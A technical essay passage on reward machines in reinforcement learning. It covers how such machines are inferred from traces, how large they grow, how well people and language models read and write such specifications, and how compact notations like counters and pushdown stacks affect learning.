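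In the five-parcel task, L* might first query visits to the depot after zero and one parcel, and then propose a machine that never gives a reward. Suppose the counterexample is a trace with five parcels and a reward of 1. L* then queries shorter versions of this trace, including three and four parcels followed by the depot. Both give a reward of 0, so the program sets the threshold at five. It could not check those two cases when it had only the four fixed traces.

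L* removes the difficulty that Gold identified, but a large machine still takes many questions to learn, because L* has to test each label in each state at least once. For 20 rooms and a depot, that is about 22 million questions, and an agent may need a whole episode to answer each one. As Shehab and colleagues note, the algorithm also assumes an oracle that can answer both kinds of question. In reinforcement learning, there may be nobody who knows whether a proposed machine is correct, so the agent can only use the machine until a reward contradicts it.

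Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, apply a similar idea to a harder problem. Their program receives no rewards or labels, only information about how an expert acts after each path through the grid. It therefore has to infer both which squares count as the same event and how the machine moves between states.

The program starts from a collection of machines that fit the short paths. It then looks for two longer paths that end on the same square and lead to the same state in some machines but to different states in others, ideally with an even split. If the expert acts differently after the two paths, the true machine must have been in different states, so the program can discard about half the candidates. If the expert acts the same way, the program can discard none, because different states can lead to the same behaviour.

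One test used the patrol of four rooms on a 4 × 4 grid, whose machine has four states. All paths of up to nine steps produced 414 million pairs that had to end in different states, and these took up about 25 gigabytes. The program solved a sample of the pairs, and the whole process took 7,186 seconds on average. The version that chose its own paths stored 292,000 pairs, looked up to 13 steps ahead and took 3,545 seconds. About two-thirds of that time was spent on the initial problem, which used paths of up to six steps. In a separate set of 30 trials, 96.6% reached the correct machine and labelling by step 13. When the program chose paths at random, an average of 378 candidates remained.

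Choosing paths well therefore halved the time and greatly reduced the memory. But a machine with only four states still took about an hour, because the program had to discover the labels as well.

### How many traces a large machine needs

Even a faster solver would need enough data to identify the machine. A machine with *n* states and *m* labels has *nm* entries in its transition table, and each entry can be any of the *n* states. Identifying one of the *n*^(*nm*) possible tables takes about *nm* log₂ *n* bits of information, or slightly less if machines that differ only in the names of their states count as the same. This is about 113,000 bits for the ten-room task, which has 1,024 live states and 11 labels, and about 440 million bits for 20 rooms. An episode that ends in a single reward of 0 or 1 supplies at most one bit.

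Each episode ends at the first visit to the depot, so a trace shows the reward at the depot for only one set of rooms. Without any assumption about the rule, even a program that knew every move between live states would need a trace for each set, which is 1,024 traces for ten rooms and 1,048,576 for 20.

The right assumption can remove the need for nearly all the traces otherwise required. Suppose we specify in advance that the courier must visit every room on a list, and the program only has to infer which rooms are on it. With 20 rooms there are 2²⁰ possible lists, so 20 bits are enough to identify the right one, and 20 traces can supply them. In each trace the courier skips a different room, visits all the others and earns nothing, which proves that the skipped room is on the list.

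The amount of data needed therefore depends on which machines the program considers, and much less on the size of the machine it infers. A compact notation helps because it makes rules such as "visit all" short, so a program that tries short descriptions first will reach them early. If the true rule is irregular, such as a different reward for each set of rooms, the program still has to observe the reward for each set, whatever notation it uses.

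Traces may also need to be long. Shehab and colleagues prove in both papers that histories of up to |*S*|*u*² steps are sufficient, where |*S*| is the number of environment states and *u* is an upper limit on the number of machine states. In the proof, the true machine and the inferred one run side by side in the same environment. The environment and the two machines have at most |*S*|*u*² combinations of states, so any longer history must return to an earlier combination. Cutting out that loop gives a shorter history with the same ending, so the longer one adds no new evidence.

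For the four-room patrol, the formula gives 16 × 4² = 256 steps, although six were enough when the program had the labels. For a machine with 64 states on 100 squares, it gives 409,600 steps. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so a program could not list all the histories that are anywhere near that long.

Successful traces can be especially hard to collect, because the agent has to complete the task without being told what the task is. In one of their settings, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues needed about 88,600 episodes to collect enough successful traces for filling a bucket with milk when the agent explored with basic actions, but only about 690 when it reused policies from simpler tasks. Their program also needed several short successful traces. When it started with only one successful trace, it timed out in every version of their CraftWorld grid.

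### Limits that no trace reaches

An agent that keeps acting tends to correct a threshold that is too low, because it brings too few parcels and earns nothing. The error remains when the set of traces is fixed. If those traces never show what happens after three or four parcels, a faster solver will still find the same wrong threshold.

An upper limit is harder to discover. Suppose an episode fails if the courier uses more than 1,000 units of fuel, but every trace uses fewer than 600. A machine with no states for fuel fits all the data, while one that tracks fuel up to the limit needs about a thousand live states. The smallest machine that fits the traces therefore has no limit. The courier may follow that machine successfully for a long time and find out about the limit only when a longer route takes it past 1,000. Careful demonstrations make this worse, because an expert who stays well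 within a limit never shows where it is.

Large counts make the necessary traces impractical to collect. To discover an order for 999,999 parcels, the agent would have to visit the hatch 999,999 times in one episode without knowing of any reason to do so. In the hardest CraftWorld setting that Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tested, the successful traces given to the program averaged between 7 and 45 steps, depending on the task.

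Preferring the smallest machine can also hide the difference between success and failure. In an example from Shehab and colleagues, a robot should stack blocks in one arrangement and then another without passing through a forbidden one. Success earns a reward of 1 at every later step, while passing through the forbidden arrangement earns 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. After either outcome, the robot's actions don't affect its reward, so the expert acts at random. The program's only input is the expert's actions, so it can't distinguish the two outcomes.

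The true machine has four states. When Shehab and colleagues allowed four states, more than 1,000 machines fitted the data. When they allowed only three, the program found a machine that also fitted. This is consistent with their theorem, which guarantees only a machine that leads to the same behaviour. But someone who used the inferred machine to check whether the robot had succeeded could get the wrong answer.

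### Where the experiments stopped

In the milk task, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues compared their hierarchical method with four ways of inferring a flat machine. The hierarchical method had earlier learned a machine for making a bucket, which took about a second, and could call it. Each figure is an average over five runs on open 7 × 7 grids, with a two-hour limit.

| Method | Time | States | Edges |
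|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | 1.5 s | 3 | 2 |
| The same program, flat machine | 3.2 s | 4 | 3 |
| JIRP, which uses satisfiability solving | 17.1 s | 4 | 3 |
| DeepSynth, which uses program synthesis | 325.6 s | 13.4 | 93.2 |
| LRM, which uses discrete optimisation | 347.5 s | 4 | 14 |

DeepSynth and LRM search for a machine that predicts the next label. In CraftWorld the agent can encounter most objects at any time, so these methods tend to fit accidental patterns in the traces. DeepSynth's machines had more than three times as many states as the task needed.

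Furelos-Blanco and colleagues report that inferring an informative flat machine was infeasible for three harder tasks (making a book, a book and quill, and a cake), while the hierarchical method took a few minutes at most. Flattening the hierarchies gives machines with 9 states for the book, 15 for the cake and 24 for the book and quill. DeepSynth returned machines averaging about 13 to 17 states for these tasks, but they barely reflected the tasks' structure.

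Results were similar in WaterWorld, where the agent has to touch coloured balls in a given order. One task had two sequences of two colours, where either sequence could come first, and its flat machine has eight states. The methods for flat machines timed out on this task, while the hierarchical program needed a few seconds. The notation for edges also mattered, because three of the flat methods wrote a separate edge for each set of events instead of using a formula. For the task "red, then green", this could mean 64 edges instead of two.

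The hierarchy makes each search smaller, but someone has to supply suitable simpler tasks and state how many levels of calls each task needs. A growing library of machines also slows the search, because every machine in it is another possible label for an edge. In the hardest CraftWorld setting, inferring the book's top machine took 302 seconds when the program could call any lower-level machine and 62 seconds when it could call only the machines it needed.

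Ardon and colleagues' experiments allow a closer comparison of notations because both of their programs use ILASP. One infers ordinary reward machines, and the other infers first-order machines, whose edges can have conditions such as "all yellow checkpoints visited". Each search was limited to one hour. For a task with two yellow checkpoints, both programs found the correct machine, the first-order program after three rounds of training and the ordinary one after four. In another task, the agent had to avoid lava and visit any green checkpoint except one. The two machines had the same number of states, and the agents performed about equally well.

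The difference appeared in the task of visiting any blue checkpoint, then all the yellow ones, then checkpoint 7, then the goal. The first-order program found its five-state machine, but the ordinary program needed seven states and timed out. With the rejecting state and all 13 events on the grid included, the formula gives 6 × 7 × 2 × 26 = 2,184 candidate rules for the ordinary machine, where *k* is 2 because either of two blue checkpoints will do. The first-order program has extra rules for "any" and "all" for each colour, but with fewer states and *k* = 1 it has only about 1,000 in total.

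The first-order machine also stays the same size when the grid has more yellow checkpoints. Ardon and colleagues' program inferred it from scratch with four checkpoints and with six. An ordinary machine for six checkpoints has 64 live states, and to infer it the program would have to choose from tens of thousands of candidate rules.

The smallest ordinary machines that the programs in these two papers failed to infer had seven, eight and nine states. Visiting four rooms in any order takes 16 live states, and an order for 30 parcels takes 31. The book and the two colour sequences also offered several routes to the goal, which added to the difficulty, so a simple chain of the same length might be easier to infer. Still, the searches failed on machines far smaller than those that would cause problems for an agent given the machine.

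## Can a person read, write and check a machine this large?

Researchers often recommend reward machines because people can read them. Parac and Ardon call them interpretable, and *ARM-FM* describes machines written by language models as "both interpretable and easily modifiable". The tasks in these papers need only small machines, such as one for gathering wood, stone, iron and a diamond in that order.

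A reader may need to say what earns a reward, predict the reward for a particular trace, find an error or change a limit. Predicting a reward stays fairly easy as the machine grows, but the other three tasks become much harder.

### One wrong edge among 4,000

Suppose an order calls for exactly nine letters, nine boxes and nine tubes, and a tenth parcel of any kind ends the episode with no reward. The machine needs 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 live states. If we leave out steps where nothing happens, each live state has four edges, one each for a letter, a box, a tube and the depot. Of these 4,000 edges, 2,700 join two live states, 1,299 lead to "failed" and one leads to "done".

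To predict the reward for a trace, a reader starts at the row for no parcels and looks up one edge per event, for at most 28 lookups. If the rows are in order and have names such as "4 letters, 7 boxes, 2 tubes", the size of the table hardly slows the reader down.

Suppose one edge is wrong. When the courier has four letters, seven boxes and two tubes, another letter should take the machine to the state for five letters, but the edge leads to the state for six. From then on the machine's count is one letter too high. If the courier goes on to fill the order correctly, the ninth letter ends the episode with no reward, but it earns 1 if it stops at eight letters and collects nine of everything else.

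The error has no effect unless the courier collects a letter while holding exactly those numbers of parcels. A tester who collects all of one kind, then all of the next, will never reach it, whichever kind comes first. Treating parcels of the same kind as identical, the 27 parcels can be collected in about 228 billion orders, and one in 344 of these uses the faulty edge. A tester who tries 100 orders at random has a 75% chance of missing the edge every time, and needs just over 1,000 for a 95% chance of using it at least once.

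Some edges are far less likely to come up in random tests. Only one random order in 4.7 million uses the edge for collecting the first letter after all the boxes and tubes. A tester who collects one kind at a time, with letters last, would use that edge in a single run, so it helps to combine random tests with systematic ones.

Testing every edge takes at least 1,300 episodes, because each edge to "failed" or "done" ends an episode. Even then, a test can use the faulty edge without exposing it, because the courier earns nothing, as it should, if it goes straight from there to the depot. Reading the table instead would take about five and a half hours at five seconds per edge, and nearly all the rows look alike.

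Changing the limit from nine to ten adds 331 live states and 1,324 edges. It also changes 301 existing edges. The 300 edges that led to "failed" on a tenth parcel must now lead to new states, and the edge for visiting the depot with nine of each kind must lead to "failed".

The same task takes three lines as a rule with counters, where *N* = 9:

1. Start with a count of 0 for letters, boxes and tubes.
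2. For each parcel, add 1 to the count for its kind. If that count exceeds *N*, end the episode with reward 0.
3. At the depot, end the episode, with reward 1 if all three counts equal *N* and 0 otherwise.

Changing the limit now means changing one number. Errors are also easier to find, because each line applies to many situations. If the writer adds 2 for each letter, every correct order fails by the fifth letter, so the writer will see the mistake in the first test. A rule can still be wrong for just one combination of counts, but usually only if someone has written a special case for it.

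### Writing an unrolled machine

Bester and colleagues say that generating such machines for their office task with mail and coffee required "complex algorithms", and that the machines were difficult to specify and verify.

This is the authors' own experience, not a user study, and they were arguing for their own notation, which the 2024 thesis calls more intuitive to specify than reward machines. How hard a generator is to write depends on the task. Three nested loops, one for each kind of parcel, are enough for the order of 27 parcels. The office task is harder because the number of coffees and deliveries must match the amount of mail.

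### How often people misread short specifications

Experiments with other notations give some idea of how well people read formal specifications. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 adults on signal temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "the speed stays below 2 between seconds 10 and 20". Participants saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, with a specification for the blue team's plans. They had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, some plans that met it would lose, or no plan could meet it.

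Each participant judged 30 cases and received extra pay for correct answers. On average they got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, compared with about 33% for random guessing among the three answers. They did better on valid specifications than on invalid ones. They were wrong more often than right when a specification allowed the blue team to lose, which is the kind of error a safety reviewer most needs to spot.

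People who knew formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, scored higher on average. But the 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar with them were about equally confident when they were right and when they were wrong. Siu and colleagues presented the specifications as formulas, indented English text and decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the English, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy. Clear names for a reward machine's states might therefore make the machine more pleasant to read without making errors easier to find.

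The complexity of the specification had no significant effect either, although complex ones showed a slight trend towards more errors. The specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols, so this result is weak evidence about a table with 4,000 edges. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed formal specifications were interpretable. None had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

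Hurley (2024), a follow-up that also has *STL* in its title, tested whether active learning would help people check specifications. Average accuracy was 65%, and active learning made no significant difference, with or without feedback.

Other studies measure reading and writing separately. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied linear temporal logic (LTL), the version of LTLf for traces that never end. The project began after a roboticist introducing the logic at a research talk made a mistake that nobody in the audience corrected. In the main surveys, a class of 57 students, 29 researchers and a later group of 11 students translated between short formulas and English. The three groups got 23%, 15% and 24% of the answers wrong when translating formulas into English, and 47%, 28% and 47% wrong when writing formulas from English descriptions.

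The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always" (G). Suppose a designer wants a door to stay shut from the moment an alarm first sounds. The correct formula is G(alarm → G shut). Without the second G, the door has to be shut only at steps when the alarm is sounding. Many students also misunderstood "until" (U), thinking that φ U ψ could be true even if ψ never happened.

*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, extended this work to LTLf. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers on three tasks. The British students and the researchers answered questions about LTLf and how it differs from LTL, while the American students worked only with LTL.

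| Group | People | Judging whether a trace fits a formula | Describing a formula in English | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British students, 2023 | 22 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| British students, 2024 | 18 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Researchers from a symposium on the logic | 24 | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| American students before a lecture | 31 | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| American students after a lecture | 24 | 20% | 39% | 63% |

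Greenman and colleagues warn against comparing percentages between groups, because the numbers of questions differed. The British students had also just had a lecture on LTLf, while the researchers who took part had no lesson beforehand. Within every group, however, judging a trace was easiest and writing a formula was hardest. For a reward machine, judging a trace corresponds to predicting the trace's reward, and describing a formula corresponds to saying what the machine rewards.

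These formulas were all short, so even a compact notation can be easy to misunderstand. A designer who replaces 1,000 states with a formula has much less to read but may get the formula wrong.

Statecharts are closer to reward machines in form. David Harel introduced them in 1987 as state diagrams in which one state can contain others and several parts can run in parallel. A statechart for the order of 27 parcels could have three parallel parts with ten states each, for a total of 30 states instead of 1,000. In *The Impact of Structural Complexity on the Understandability of UML Statechart Diagrams*, Cruz-Lemus, Maes and colleagues tested how complexity affects people's understanding of these diagrams. One of their measures, which covered the numbers of states, events, conditions and transitions, had a significant effect.

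Grouping states doesn't always help the reader, however. Cruz Lemus, Genero and colleagues (2009) ran a series of experiments on diagrams with composite states, which contain other states, and got inconclusive results. Composite states seemed to help people acquire knowledge from the diagrams, but the experiments cast doubt on whether they improved understanding or memory more generally. The results also depended on the participants' experience and the size of the diagrams.

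None of these experiments used reward machines, so they can't show how quickly people's accuracy falls as a reward machine grows. They do show the need to test readers on a particular task before calling a notation interpretable.

### Language models as authors

Language models can write small reward machines reliably. Parac and Ardon gave the model Gemma-4-31B twelve tasks, ten times each, and compared its machines with machines written by experts. In 114 of the 120 runs, the machine was equivalent to the expert's on every trace. The other six machines were malformed. When the researchers supplied the names of the events, all 120 machines were correct.

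These tasks were much smaller than the parcel order. One of the longer ones, visiting six objects in order of colour with two of each colour, needs nine live states. The model also split each task into separate small machines, which the method then combined, so it didn't have to write the whole machine in one piece.

*ARM-FM* tested several open language models on 1,000 tasks. The models had to write the reward machine, the code that detects events and a description of each state. Larger models produced correct results more often. One model, Mistral-Small, was better at writing valid machines than at writing the event code. Even a correct machine gives wrong rewards if that code sends it the wrong labels. Another language model judged the answers, so the scores depend on how well it spots mistakes. The experiment did not compare reward machines of different sizes.

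In 2023, Bester and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a machine that rewards collecting and delivering one item of mail. It gave a correct table with 12 entries, but described the machine as having three states and then listed four. A reader can easily notice this mistake in such a small table. For the order of 27 parcels, it makes more sense to ask a language model for the three-line rule, or for a short program that generates the machine, than for a list of 4,000 edges, because a person can read the rule or the program.

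### Checking every edge by program

People don't have to check a large machine by hand. If a designer has two machines that should give the same rewards, a program can compare them completely:

1. Start with the pair of start states.
2. For each possible label, find the next state and the reward in both machines.
3. If the rewards differ, report the labels that led there.
4. Otherwise, add the new pair of states to the list, unless it is already there or both states are terminal.
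5. Stop when every pair on the list has been checked.

Two identical copies of the machine for 27 parcels produce only 1,000 pairs of live states, with four labels to check for each. A program can check them all almost instantly. If one copy has the faulty edge, the program finds it without guessing which combination of counts to test. If it checks shorter traces first, it reports one with 27 steps, in which the courier collects eight letters, nine boxes and nine tubes and then goes to the depot. The faulty machine gives a reward of 1 for this trace, and the correct one gives 0.

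A program can also minimise a machine by merging states that give the same rewards for every future sequence of inputs. This makes the machine easier to inspect, but it doesn't correct mistakes. The machine with the faulty edge still has 1,000 distinguishable live states, so minimising it would leave the error in place.

Without a second machine, the designer can check a general condition, such as "no courier earns a reward with fewer than nine letters". The program follows every edge while keeping its own count of letters, and again finds the trace with eight. But it can only check conditions that someone has written down, and those may be wrong.

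Exhaustive checking works well for thousands or even millions of states, because computers can store the whole machine, but it too becomes impractical as the number of states grows. An order for nine parcels of each of twelve kinds needs a trillion live states, so a program would have to work from the counters without listing every state.

### Which text is the specification?

If people read the formula or the generating program instead of the machine, that text is the real specification, and the machine is like compiled code, which few people read. The machine's size then matters much less to the reader, but someone has to check both the text and the program that turns it into a machine.

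Suppose the generator is written in Python and uses `range(9)` for each count, which produces 0 to 8 instead of 0 to 9. The generator builds 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 live states and gives the reward for eight parcels of each kind. Comparing two machines from this generator won't reveal the error, because both contain it. A single test with nine parcels of each kind will, because the error affects every order. Anyone who has worked out the minimum number of states will also notice that 729 is too few.

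The designer should make changes in the generator, not in the machine it produces. If someone corrects an edge by hand, the correction disappears the next time the generator runs. Until then, anyone who reads only the generator will misunderstand what the agent is rewarded for.

A correct generator can still implement the wrong task. The customer might want at least nine parcels of each kind, while the designer has assumed exactly nine. Both versions need 1,000 live states, and a program can build either one correctly.

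It can, however, find a trace on which the two versions differ, such as ten letters, nine boxes, nine tubes and then the depot. The customer then only has to say whether that delivery should earn a reward. Siu and colleagues similarly suggest showing people example runs alongside a specification. In Greenman and colleagues' surveys, people made the fewest mistakes when judging individual traces, so asking about a trace is probably more reliable than asking the customer to approve a formula or a diagram. This method can reveal a misunderstanding only if someone has thought to build a second machine that encodes it.

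## What does a compact notation save, and which costs remain?

The three-line rule for nine letters, nine boxes and nine tubes saves a reader from checking 4,000 edges, but an agent that learns from the rule by plain Q-learning still needs separate values for 1,000 combinations of counts.

A configuration is a machine's state together with everything else the machine stores, such as counter values. If a compact machine has finitely many reachable configurations, unrolling it gives a flat machine with one state for each. The compact machine therefore has at least as many reachable configurations as the minimal equivalent flat machine has states. It can make learning easier only if the agent can treat many configurations alike.

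### Counters and numeric variables

Bester and colleagues' counting automata can test only whether a counter is zero, so an automaton for the 27 parcels has to count down. It first adds 9 to each of three counters, then subtracts 1 from the matching counter for each parcel. A parcel whose counter is already at zero ends the episode, and a visit to the depot earns a reward of 1 if all three counters are at zero. After the first step, the automaton needs only one live state. Its counters have 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible combinations, as many as the flat machine has live states.

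Bester and colleagues define the agent's state space as

*S* × (*U* ∪ *F*) × {1, …, Γ}^*k*,

where *S* is the set of environment states, *U* and *F* are the automaton's live and terminal states, and *k* is the number of counters. Γ is the same upper limit on each counter as in their method for unrolling, and it can be far too high. With 100-step episodes and a first step that adds 9, Γ is 100 × 9 = 900, and three counters have 729 million combinations, although only 1,000 can occur. As written, the algorithm for counterfactual updates loops over all of them at every step.

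Bester and colleagues suggest looping only over the counter values the agent has already seen. This skips impossible combinations, but also possible ones the agent hasn't reached yet. A courier that has never collected more than two parcels of any kind updates at most 27 combinations. When it collects a third letter for the first time, it has learned nothing about what to do next, even though the grid works as before.

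Levina and colleagues' numeric reward machines use variables that can only decrease, such as the number of boxes still to collect. Every variable must have a finite set of values, and the designer has to unroll the numeric machine into an ordinary reward machine before the agent can learn from it. The notation therefore saves design work but does not reduce the number of states in the machine used for learning.

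A count can also leave out information that the agent needs. If boxes disappear when the agent collects them, a variable with 21 values is enough to give the right rewards for 20 boxes. But the agent can't plan a short route without knowing which boxes remain. If the machine doesn't store which of the 2²⁰ possible sets remains, the agent has to observe it in the environment.

### Numbers that need no memory

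A number that matters only at the present step, such as a temperature, adds no configurations. *Do It for HER*, by Olivieri, Lasca and colleagues, uses LTLf modulo theories, which extends LTLf with conditions on numbers and other kinds of data. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot has to come within a distance *r* of an object that has the right ID and weighs less than 10. With an ordinary reward machine, a programmer would write a labelling function to detect this. With LTLf modulo theories, the designer writes the condition in the formula, and a general-purpose solver checks it at each step.

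To build the machine, a program replaces each condition with a letter, which leaves an ordinary LTLf formula, and translates that into a DFA.

The full logic also has a "lookahead" operator, which compares a variable's value now with its value at the next step, as in "the tank will hold less fuel at the next step than it does now". The full logic is undecidable, so no algorithm can always tell whether a formula can be satisfied. Olivieri and colleagues therefore remove the operator, and argue that rewards don't need it. Without it, a formula can use any current reading but can't add up fuel use over time. The DFA still needs a state for each stage of the task.

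Writing the numbers in the formula can also help the agent because target coordinates can serve as goals for hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever the agent ended up. Olivieri and colleagues combined this method with counterfactual updates and tested it on four parking tasks, with 20 runs of each. The combination was best or close to best on all four, and it was the only method to learn a successful policy for the hardest. However, it adds two artificial copies of every trajectory for each DFA state, which would be about two million copies of each trajectory for a machine with 2²⁰ states.

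### One edge for all the yellow checkpoints

To evaluate the condition "all yellow checkpoints visited", a first-order machine records what the agent has visited since the machine entered its current state. The agent also has to know which checkpoints remain, so Ardon and colleagues add one bit per yellow checkpoint to the agent's state. With six checkpoints, there are 63 incomplete sets of visited checkpoints and one further state for going to the goal. The total is 64 configurations, the same as the number of live states in the flat machine.

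The compact notation still reduces the number of policies to train, because Ardon and colleagues train a separate neural network policy for each live machine state. With six yellow checkpoints, an ordinary machine would need 64 policies. The first-order machine needs two, and only the policy for visiting checkpoints takes the six extra bits as inputs. That network can learn how to reach one checkpoint and reuse the skill regardless of which others the agent has visited. Even with two checkpoints, where the first-order machine needs two policies and the ordinary machine needs four, the agent with the first-order machine learned significantly faster.

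Ardon and colleagues also took the machine and policies they had trained with two yellow checkpoints and used them on grids with four and six. They left the policy for going to the goal unchanged, but retrained the policy for visiting the yellow checkpoints, starting from the old one, because it now had to handle 16 or 64 combinations of bits instead of four.

In both cases the agent learned much faster than one that started from scratch. The one starting from scratch also had to infer the machine, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of reusing policies. Another comparison comes closer, because both agents reused the machine and their earlier training. In that comparison, separate policies for each machine state transferred better than a single policy for the whole machine.

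### Twenty small automata

Twenty two-state automata, one for each of 20 rooms to visit, have only 40 states in total, but their combined state can take 2²⁰ values. The network in *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* encodes each automaton separately and then joins the results at an "AND" node, so its input grows linearly with the number of rooms.

The policy then has to act well in combinations that were not in its training. The researchers trained the encoder on combinations of at most five automata with at most ten states each, and it succeeded on nearly 100% of tasks with up to ten automata. Ten automata with one goal each have up to 1,024 combinations of finished and unfinished goals, compared with 32 for five. In this test, the network chose which event happened next and did not have to move around a grid. On a 7 × 7 grid of letters, policies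 with a pre-trained encoder completed over 95% of tasks like those in training, while policies without pre-training barely learned. These are good results, but 20 rooms would have about a thousand times as many combinations as ten.

In *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, an encoder turns each automaton into a short list of numbers, but the theoretical guarantee still depends on the number of automata. The guarantee is an upper bound on how many steps an agent takes with a clearly suboptimal policy. The bound is polynomial in |*S*| × |*D*|, where *D* is the set of automata that the agent may have to follow. *D* must include whatever remains of a task after each possible step. If the task is to visit 20 rooms in any order, each set of unvisited rooms leaves a different task, so *D* has at least 2²⁰ members.

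Even a single count can be split into small automata. Three cycles of 7, 11 and 13 states, each recording the remainder when the number of parcels is divided by its length, can together distinguish 1,001 counts with 31 states. However, the remainders would be hard for a network to learn from, because counts that are far apart can share most of them. For example, 923 and 1,000 are 77 parcels apart but share two of their three remainders.

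### A monitor needs only one configuration

A monitor is a program that tracks events and computes the reward but doesn't choose actions. It stores its current configuration and overwrites it at each step. A 20-bit counter is enough for an order of 999,999 parcels. If a delivery earns a reward only when someone requested it exactly 20 steps earlier, the monitor needs one bit for each of the last 20 steps. For the same task, a tabular agent in an environment with 100 squares and four actions needs 2²⁰ × 400 values, or about 419 million.

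Programs that search text with regular expressions work like monitors, and they show how little computation monitoring can take. Google's RE2 and some other tools create a deterministic state only when the text first leads to it. For a text of 1,000 symbols, they therefore create at most 1,001 of the 2,097,152 states for `.*a.{20}`. Similarly, an agent can create table entries only when it needs them. But as it explores over many episodes, it keeps reaching new configurations, and it has to return to each one often enough to learn its values.

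A search program can avoid using a separate state for each count. *Fast Matching of Regular Patterns with Synchronizing Counting* (Holík, Síč and colleagues, 2023) uses automata that store whole sets of counts. If the current counts are 3, 7 and 12, the program can store the number 12 and the list 9, 5, 0, and recover each count by subtracting each list entry from 12. To add 1 to every count, it changes the 12 to 13 and leaves the list unchanged.

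Holík and colleagues prove that, for a large class of expressions, search time doesn't depend on the size of the counting limits. In this class, counted repetitions aren't nested, and a text made of *n* repetitions can't begin with *n* + 1 of them. Of the non-trivial expressions in their collection that had no nested counting, 99.6% met the second condition.

Some of the remaining expressions force the program to copy a set of counts, which is slow if the set is large. *Efficient Regex Matching with Sparse Counting-Sets* (Berglund, van der Merwe and Sung, 2026) reduces the copying by deleting counts that can't affect the result. If an expression allows 5 to 10 repetitions and the running counts are 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, the program can keep just 4 and 10, because 10 is in the allowed range now and 4 will be in it after each of the next six increases.

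For a range of 85 to 100, this method stores at most 12 counts instead of up to 100. It saves nothing when the expression requires an exact number, as `.*a.{20}` does. It also helps few expressions in practice. Berglund and colleagues found that only 1.0% of the counting expressions in a large collection of code needed copying, and 2.8% of those in a set of rules for detecting network attacks.

However, an agent may not learn reliably from a monitor that gives the right rewards if it can't see the monitor's state. Donnelly and colleagues compared their agent, which could see the state, with an earlier system that used the same monitoring language but hid the state from the agent. On a counting task, the agent that could see the state learned successfully. The other agent, like a courier next to the depot with no memory of its parcels, did not learn reliably.

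### When the policy can ignore the count

The agent may not need to see the whole configuration. Suppose the courier has an order for exactly 30 parcels and is standing on the hatch. Each further parcel takes two steps, one off the hatch and one back on. The depot is ten steps away, and the discount factor is 0.99.

With one parcel, the courier needs 58 steps to collect the other 29 and ten more to reach the depot, so the reward of 1 is worth 0.99⁶⁷, or about 0.51. With 29 parcels it needs 12 steps, so the reward is worth 0.99¹¹, or about 0.90. Although the values differ, the best action in both cases is to step off the hatch and back on. The courier should head for the depot only when it has 30 parcels.

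The policy therefore needs only one bit of memory, to record whether the order is complete. For an order of 999,999 parcels on a grid of 100 squares with four actions, this reduces the table from 400 million entries to 800. The monitor still has to count the parcels so that it changes the bit at the right time.

Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues study policies that see only part of a machine's memory in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*. Their machines have a stack, a list that the machine can change only at the top. A *k*-policy sees the environment's state, the machine's state and the top *k* symbols of the stack. If configurations that look the same to the *k*-policy always have the same value and the same set of best actions, the best *k*-policy performs as well as the best policy that sees the whole stack.

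The courier's order shows that this condition is stricter than necessary. Suppose the stack starts with 30 symbols and the machine removes one for each parcel. A 1-policy's only information about the stack is whether any symbols are left, which is all the courier needs to act optimally. But configurations that the policy can't distinguish have values of 0.51 and 0.90, so the task doesn't meet the condition.

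The proof in the paper uses only the best actions. A policy that takes a best action in every configuration is optimal, even if the values differ, so it is enough for configurations that look the same to share at least one best action.

Unequal values still matter while the agent is learning. A Q-learning agent with a 1-policy keeps a single entry for configurations whose true values range from 0.51 to 0.90, so updates from different configurations move the entry toward different values. The usual proof of convergence doesn't cover this case, and the agent may be unable to find an optimal 1-policy even if one exists.

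In one of Varricchione and colleagues' experiments, the agent had to visit the letter A until it turned into B, which happened with probability one half at each visit, and then visit C as many times as it had visited A. An agent using ordinary Q-learning found a good 1-policy, and it learned about as fast as an agent with a counting automaton and counterfactual updates. The agent that saw the whole stack had not mastered the task by the end of training.

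Different values can also lead to different best actions. Suppose that, at one unpredictable moment, the courier may abandon the order for an immediate reward of 0.6. If it is on the hatch with nine parcels, it should accept, because finishing the order is worth 0.599, but with ten parcels it should refuse, because finishing is worth 0.611. This decision depends only on whether the count is below ten, so the policy still doesn't need the exact number.

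Ignoring the memory is harder in the task of visiting 20 rooms, because the best next room depends on which ones remain. If the courier always starts on the same square and never slips, the best tour visits the rooms in a fixed order and passes through at most 21 of the 1,048,576 sets of rooms. A courier who knows this tour needs to store only those sets. But to find it, the courier has to compare it with tours that pass through other sets.

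### The top of the stack in a maze

The difference between a full policy and a *k*-policy can be very large. Suppose a stack uses *g* different symbols, an episode lasts *n* steps, and each transition adds at most *m* symbols. If the machine can make up to *e* extra transitions that add symbols before it reads the next label, the stack holds at most *nm*(*e* + 1) symbols.

| What the policy sees | Possible stack contents, *g* ≥ 2 | Possible stack contents, *g* = 1 |
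|---|---|---|
| The whole stack | On the order of *g*^(*nm*(*e*+1)) | *nm*(*e* + 1) + 1 |
| The top *k* symbols | On the order of *g*^*k* | *k* + 1 |

A stack with one kind of symbol is a counter, so the number of possible contents grows only linearly with the length of the episode. With two or more kinds, the growth is exponential for a policy that takes the whole stack as input. The size of a *k*-policy doesn't depend on the length of the episode.

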